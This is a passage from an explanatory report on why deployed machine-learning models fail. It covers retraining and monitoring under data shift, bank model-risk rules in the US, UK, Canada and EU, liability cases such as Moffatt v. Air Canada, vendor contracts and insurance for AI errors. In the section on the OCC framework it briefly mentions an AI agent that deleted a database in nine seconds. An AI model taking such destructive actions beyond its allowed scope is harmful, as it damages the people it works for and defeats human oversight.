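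Caution often lowered the score in these experiments. On one stream, the combined policy retrained 60 times in 30 runs before the inserted change, compared with 510 times for the policy that retrained at every alarm, but it still scored lower at a ratio of 1. At the same ratio, removing the trial stage, and with it the option to roll back, raised the score on 11 of 13 streams, partly because the trial rejected many new models that would have been improvements. But the score counts every error equally, so it barely reflects the benefit of avoiding a rare disaster. A hospital or a lender may reasonably keep a trial stage even if it slightly lowers the average result.

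Label delay can make such a trial impractical. The policy has to wait for outcomes three times, once to train the new model and once in each trial stage. If d is the delay and a, b and c are the times needed to collect enough cases for each step, a full cycle takes about

(d + a) + (d + b) + (d + c)

If d is 12 months, the lender would need more than three years to replace its model, and conditions might change again before it finished. If it judged models by missed payments in the first three months, replacing the model would take about ten months.

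### When retraining makes matters worse

A broken data feed can look like a change in the world. If the lender retrains while its income field holds monthly figures instead of annual ones, the new model learns that an income of $5,000 is normal, and when the supplier repairs the field, every applicant's income looks extremely high. The combined policy therefore blocks retraining when it detects corrupted data and allows it again only after 200 cases in a row look normal.

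This precaution is sensible, but the experiments do not show that it always helps. When a data stream contained faults too subtle for the data checks to catch, the combined policy rolled back about nine times per run and still made many more errors than policies that retrained on the faulty data. A likely reason is that its strict conditions left it with fewer cases to learn from.

Recent data can also mislead even when they are correct. If a lender approved 5,000 loans four months ago, perhaps 50 have defaulted and 100 have been repaid early. If the developers train a model only on the 150 loans with a known outcome, a third of their examples are defaults. The lender has to wait until every loan in a group has had the same time to default.

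A small set of recent cases may contain less information than the old model already holds. When Dasari updated the model slightly after every outcome, none of the retraining policies was meaningfully better than never retraining. On the loan data, accuracy was 71.5% without retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining, which temporarily discarded what the model had learned from older data. Continuous updating is attractive where outcomes arrive quickly, but it gives an organisation no finished version to test before release.

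Retraining also produces a new model from the same pipeline, so the lender may by chance replace a good version with a worse one. Comparing the two models' answers will not show which is better. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that if the relation between inputs and outcomes has reversed, a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one on almost every case. Without outcome data, a more reliable warning sign is that the new model gives everyone the same answer while the old model's answers vary.

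### What organisations do in practice

There is little evidence on how well monitoring tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers and vendors' websites. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported tests in live use. Only two of the 94 sources described monitoring for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the kind of change that input alarms miss.

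Finding the cause of a fault was the most frequently reported difficulty, named in 31 sources. Software usually detects a deviation and alerts people, who then investigate by hand. None of the sources covered all five layers that the review distinguishes, from incoming data to business results, though one of the five exists only in systems with agents.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, e-commerce firms and other technology companies. Participants tracked model outputs in six of the groups, model inputs in five, and real outcomes in only four. Faulty data were the most common kind of failure. One participant described a filter that had removed a quarter of the data for, they thought, a few months before anyone noticed.

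Five groups had no map of how data flow through their systems. One took two weeks to trace a rise in false alarms to a changed setting in a data source. The team recorded every version of its settings but had not connected those records to the alerts. If the lender marked each software update and settings change on the same chart as its approval rate, it could often find such a cause in minutes.

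Two groups dealt with missing outcomes by leaving a small share of cases untouched by the model's decisions to see what happened without them. Others could not do this because of regulation or the cost of withholding action. One of the two groups also reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together, for example when missing values in an input increased at the same time as the predictions shifted. Many teams relied on people to notice problems. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, whose team learned of odd outputs when somebody complained.

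Seven groups recruited through professional networks cannot show how common each practice is. They may well be better organised than average, since people who neglect monitoring have less reason to volunteer to discuss it.

### When the monitoring itself fails

A monitoring system can show normal values while the model fails. Bajaj (2026) calls this *Evaluation Blindness* and separates two versions of it. In the first, the available data could reveal the failure, but nobody has set up the check. For example, there may be no alarm for empty income fields, which can be fixed by adding one. In the second, no measure based on the available data could reveal the failure, so more alarms would not help. An example is a rise in defaults that has not yet reached the records.

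Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning that an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them weeks or months later. The sample is too small and selective to give a general rate, since incidents become public for many reasons. Bajaj also defines AI broadly, and one of the leading examples, the British Post Office's Horizon system, was ordinary accounting software.

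Slow changes can fail to trigger an alarm if an organisation compares each month's data only with the previous month's. Suppose the share of renters among a lender's applicants rises by 2 percentage points a month, from 50% to 70% over ten months. The stability index never exceeds 0.002 between consecutive months, but it reaches 0.17 when the lender compares applicants with the training data. The lender therefore needs a fixed baseline as well as a recent one.

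Other silent failures are simpler. A chart can keep showing the last value after the data feed has stopped, or alerts can go to an employee who has left. To check for such faults, the lender can blank out a field in a copy of its live data once a month, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long someone takes to respond.

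## Supervisory rules, legal liability and insurance

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, a guidance letter that gave American banks a method for controlling faulty models. The method includes much of the testing and monitoring that the lender has already planned, and also covers who checks a model and who can stop its use. Liability law, contracts and insurance determine who bears the loss if a faulty model passes every check.

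### The steps of model risk management

The current American version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which three federal agencies issued jointly. The method starts with an inventory of all models in use or under development. The lender's entry for its credit model might record the version, the owner, the data sources and the permitted uses. The inventory also shows which models depend on one another. If the credit model and the fraud model use the same income field, one broken data feed will damage both.

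The bank then ranks its models by importance. Under the guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. The bank weighs materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which grows with complexity and poor data. The credit model that the lender uses to decide on $600 million of loans a year ranks at the top. A forecast of call-centre staffing might need only an inventory entry and an occasional check on whether its use has grown. A ranking can quickly go out of date if the business relying on the model grows fast, as Zillow's home-buying business did when its revenue rose sixfold in a year.

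Experts then validate the model, normally before its first use, by examining its design, its data and the developers' tests, which may include a test on data from a later period. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means reviewers need the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get the model changed. Once the model is in use, the organisation compares its predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis) and monitors for changes in products, customers or markets. The same principles apply to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret.

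The guidance does not match these steps to causes of failure. The following table does so on the basis of how each cause works:

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Several models that share a data source or vendor | All three causes within a single model |
| Ranking by importance | Nothing directly, but it decides where staff look hardest | Faults in models that rank too low |
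| Independent validation | Over-fitting and leakage; shifts that have already happened | Later shifts; underspecification, unless the reviewers retrain the model |
| Outcomes analysis | Over-fitting and shift, once outcomes are known | Which of the two is responsible; arbitrary decisions about individuals |
| Monitoring | Shift in inputs or outputs | A changed relation between inputs and outcomes, until outcomes arrive |
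| Control of vendor models | Inflated scores, if the buyer tests on its own cases | Underspecification, because the buyer cannot retrain the model |

Of these causes, the method handles underspecification worst, because nearly every step examines one finished model. The guidance mentions comparing alternative methods, and reviewers could retrain the pipeline with ten random seeds as part of that comparison, but nothing prompts them to. A bank could complete every step without learning that an equally good model would have refused 4,000 of the people the bank had approved.

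### What changed in the United States in April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The OCC issued the same text as *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, which also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The previous figure was $1 billion, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. If the lender were a bank and its loans ran for three years, its loan book could reach $1.8 billion, above the old figure and far below the new one. The guidance may still apply to smaller banks with unusually many or complex models.

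The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But in a footnote they reserve the power to act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model risk management.

Orrick also notes that the agencies left out SR 11-7's discussion of early warning measures, checks of computer code and the analysis of cases in which staff had overridden a model. They also dropped its detailed description of how to separate reviewers from developers, including in their pay. Under the new text, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure. That is true, but structure can affect rigour, because a reviewer who reports to the head of model development has little reason to ask for ten more training runs that might delay a release.

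The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management. These systems can give different answers to identical requests, and their vendors can change them without the bank's involvement.

The case for flexibility is partly practical. Banks had complained that examiners applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small banks. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that the old guidance dealt with the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. On this view, any fixed framework for generative AI would soon be out of date. A yearly validation cycle suits a scorecard better than a language model that its vendor replaces every few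 months.

Critics accept that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but object that nothing replaced it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents, because safety and soundness remain their concern. It also points out that SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and a reviewer, whereas agents often work in chains, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that examiners already have some tools to do this without new rules.

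### The missing request for information

In April, the agencies promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request imposes no duties, but it usually comes before new guidance. In June, regulators were questioning banks privately about their use of AI without prescribing anything, according to The Daily Record (2026). In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to December 2, so the agencies had apparently not issued it by then.

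The OCC partly filled the gap in another way on November 4, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots and agents. It advises examiners to judge a system by the possible consequences of its failure, not by its sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

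Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the parts of the framework most relevant to unexpected outputs. Banks may validate a system more or less often depending on how fast it changes and how much its answers vary. They may monitor average performance and also rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action in advance and one who watches and can intervene. Watching would have been too slow to stop the agent that deleted a database in nine seconds. The framework creates no duties for banks, and it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

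Other rules are also unsettled. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that their umbrella group published its own questions and risk levels for examiners in September. The Federal Reserve (2026), in *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, reports that federal agencies proposed new guidance on vendors and other third parties, also in September, then gave the public more time to comment.

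### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Supervisory statement SS1/23 from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority took effect on May 17, 2024. It covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles deal with identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the risk of models with known weaknesses. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that sorts loan applications.

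Canada's Guideline E-23 has a broader scope. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI. The country's financial supervisor published the final version in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027.

Unlike supervisory guidance, the EU's AI Act is law, and it applies beyond banking. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" uses, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. An organisation that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name is a "provider". It must keep the system appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life and state the accuracy in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit how much the system's outputs influence its future inputs.

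A deployer, which uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if the system presents a serious risk. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty bears directly on data shift. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of existing financial law. A lender that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer. A lender can also become a provider by turning a general language model into a credit scorer.

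The AI Act's duties for credit scoring were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, and in May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the agreed date is August 2, 2028. A provisional agreement has no legal effect until the EU formally adopts and publishes it, so an organisation should check the Official Journal before relying on a later date.

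| Regime | Who it mainly concerns | Generative AI | Legal force | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded | No enforceable standards | April 17, 2026 |
| UK, SS1/23 | Banks that calculate capital with their own models | Can fall within the definition | Supervisor's expectations | May 17, 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Included | Supervisor's expectations | May 1, 2027 |
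| EU, AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Included for high-risk uses | Law, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2027 under the agreed postponement |

None of these regimes expressly requires a bank to count how many decisions would change if it retrained its model. The EU's accuracy duty has a related weakness, because a provider can truthfully state a model's held-out accuracy even if its accuracy in a new market depends on the random seed used in training.

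Supervisors are also paying more attention to recovery after a failure. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Their main concern is serious disruption from cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents, but a bank can also use its backups and fallback procedures when its own model goes wrong.

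### Who pays when an output is wrong

The best-known decision about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but it linked to a page that said the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets at full price and applied for a refund, which the airline refused.

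Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation:

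1. The airline owed its customer a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the statement was accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another.
5. The reliance cost Moffatt money.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Its decisions do not bind other courts, but it relied on existing law, and its reasoning would apply equally to a human employee's mistake. The reasoning also did not depend on why the chatbot was wrong, so an organisation gains little by proving that data shift caused an error. Records of careful testing could help more, because negligence depends on whether the organisation took reasonable care.

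Other courts have held organisations responsible for automated statements. Later in February 2024, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled against a business information publisher whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The court held the publisher responsible because it had chosen to process register notices automatically.

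Makers of general chatbots have done better in court. In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the claim, and Walters could not show any damage. An internet court in Hangzhou, China, reached a similar result in a case that became public in January 2026. A chatbot had given wrong information about a university and offered compensation if it was mistaken, but the court did not treat the offer as a binding promise by the company. In Moffatt's case, by contrast, the chatbot answered questions about its own company's prices.

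A vendor may face claims from people its customers have assessed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued a company whose software screens applications for many employers. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 it let other applicants join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

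### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to defend itself by pointing to good test results.

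The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect in a complex model. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. It loses this defence if it had control over software updates and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. A company that sells a diagnostic model and lets it deteriorate as hospitals change their equipment could therefore be liable for a resulting injury.

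However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because a defective sepsis model failed to raise an alarm might have a claim, but an applicant who lost money because a lender's model refused a loan would not. Neither would a lender whose vendor's model approved bad loans. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have helped people prove fault in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

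Most of the losses in the lender's example give no outsider a claim. Additional defaults reduce the lender's own income, as overpaying for homes reduced Zillow's. The lender can pass on such a loss only through an insurance policy or a contract with its vendor.

### What vendor contracts leave out

Vendors commonly limit their total liability by contract to the fees paid in the past 12 months, as American Banker notes. If the lender pays $300,000 a year for a model that causes $3.6 million in additional defaults, it can recover at most about 8% of the loss. It may recover nothing, because contracts also tend to exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and to make the customer responsible for checking the output. Large vendors of language models often promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but that promise does not cover wrong answers.

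A promise about accuracy gives little protection unless the contract states how to measure it. A vendor that guarantees "90% accuracy on the validation set" keeps its promise even if accuracy falls to 75% in the lender's new market. The lender would need a guarantee for its own cases over a set period, with an agreed way of establishing the true outcomes. A small customer may not be able to negotiate this or a higher limit on liability, but it has a better chance of obtaining advance notice of new versions, access to logs and the right to stay on an old version for a time. These terms can help the lender detect errors sooner, though they do not compensate it.

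### Gaps in standard insurance policies

Most business insurance predates generative AI, and many policies neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. General liability insurance pays mainly for injury and property damage to others, so it would not cover losses from a bad loan. Professional liability insurance covers claims by customers over faulty services, such as wrong advice. Cyber insurance usually requires a security failure, so it usually would not cover a wrong prediction by a model that was working normally.

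Some insurers are now removing the uncertainty by excluding AI. According to American Banker, American insurers have been able since January 1, 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by adding standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The wording is optional, so two firms with apparently similar policies may have different cover. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies such as professional liability and directors' insurance. An organisation that assumes it has cover should check for such clauses at each renewal.

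### Cover for a model that underperforms

A few insurers do cover poor performance by AI systems. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered such cover since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy through the Lloyd's insurance market that pays for certain losses if a model performs worse than initially expected. The Financial Times reported that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment. According to the same report, the policy could have covered a loss like Air Canada's, but only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected overall, rather than giving a single wrong answer.

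A hypothetical policy for the lender's payslip checker shows how such cover can work. The insurer tests the model on its own set of payslips and finds an accuracy of 95%. The policy pays $100,000 for each percentage point by which measured quarterly accuracy falls below 93%, so it pays $300,000 if accuracy falls to 90%. The two-point margin is meant to prevent payments caused by chance. If staff check 2,000 random payslips a quarter, measured accuracy will almost never fall below 93% by chance. If they check only 200, chance alone will push it below 93% in about 8% of quarters.

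The insurer's own test removes most of the risk from over-fitting. The insurer can address underspecification by covering only the model version it tested and requiring another test after each retraining. The main remaining risk is data shift, and the lender knows more about its future customers than the insurer does. A lender has more reason to buy the policy if it plans to expand into an unfamiliar market, so insurers face the same adverse selection as a company that buys homes.

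### Why insurers find the risk hard to price

Insurance is cheap when losses are independent, because bad years for some customers coincide with good years for others. If an insurer covers 100 lenders that each have a 2% chance per year of a $5 million loss, it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, $30 million would cover all the claims in more than 99% of years.

If all 100 lenders use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected payment is still $10 million a year. But the insurer now pays nothing in 49 years out of 50, on average, and $500 million in the other. If investors require 8% a year on the money held in reserve, a policy that covers only expected losses and the cost of capital has these prices:

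| | Independent losses | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per policy | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reserve for all policies | $30 million | $500 million |
| Cost of the reserve per policy | $24,000 | $400,000 |
| Price per policy | $124,000 | $500,000 |

Real portfolios lie somewhere between the two columns, but insurers cannot easily tell where, because customers with different vendors may depend on the same language model, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. An insurer can reduce its exposure by limiting the total it will pay for one vendor's failure, but this leaves its customers without full cover in the kind of event that would hurt them most.

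The other difficulty is the lack of loss records. An insurer that has sold 200 one-year policies and paid two claims would estimate the annual chance of a claim at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%. For a loss of $5 million, the fair price before costs could be between $6,000 and $180,000. Under a traditional insurance rule, an insurer needs about 1,080 claims before it relies entirely on its own records. At one claim per 100 policies, it would have to sell 108,000 one-year policies first, and by then many of the models behind the early claims would no longer be in use. Data shift also affects the insurer's price, because that price is a prediction from past cases.

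Published figures contain only part of the information insurers need. According to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, cited by American Banker, the number of lawsuits related to generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. An insurer would also need to know how many organisations were using the technology and how much the cases cost.

Frequent, small errors are easier to insure because one customer's records can contain enough of them to estimate the error rate. If a lender has checked 10,000 random payslips and found 500 mistakes by the model, the insurer knows the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, as long as conditions stay the same. The insurer can't get a similarly reliable estimate from one customer's records for an agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance per task of making a $2 million mistake.
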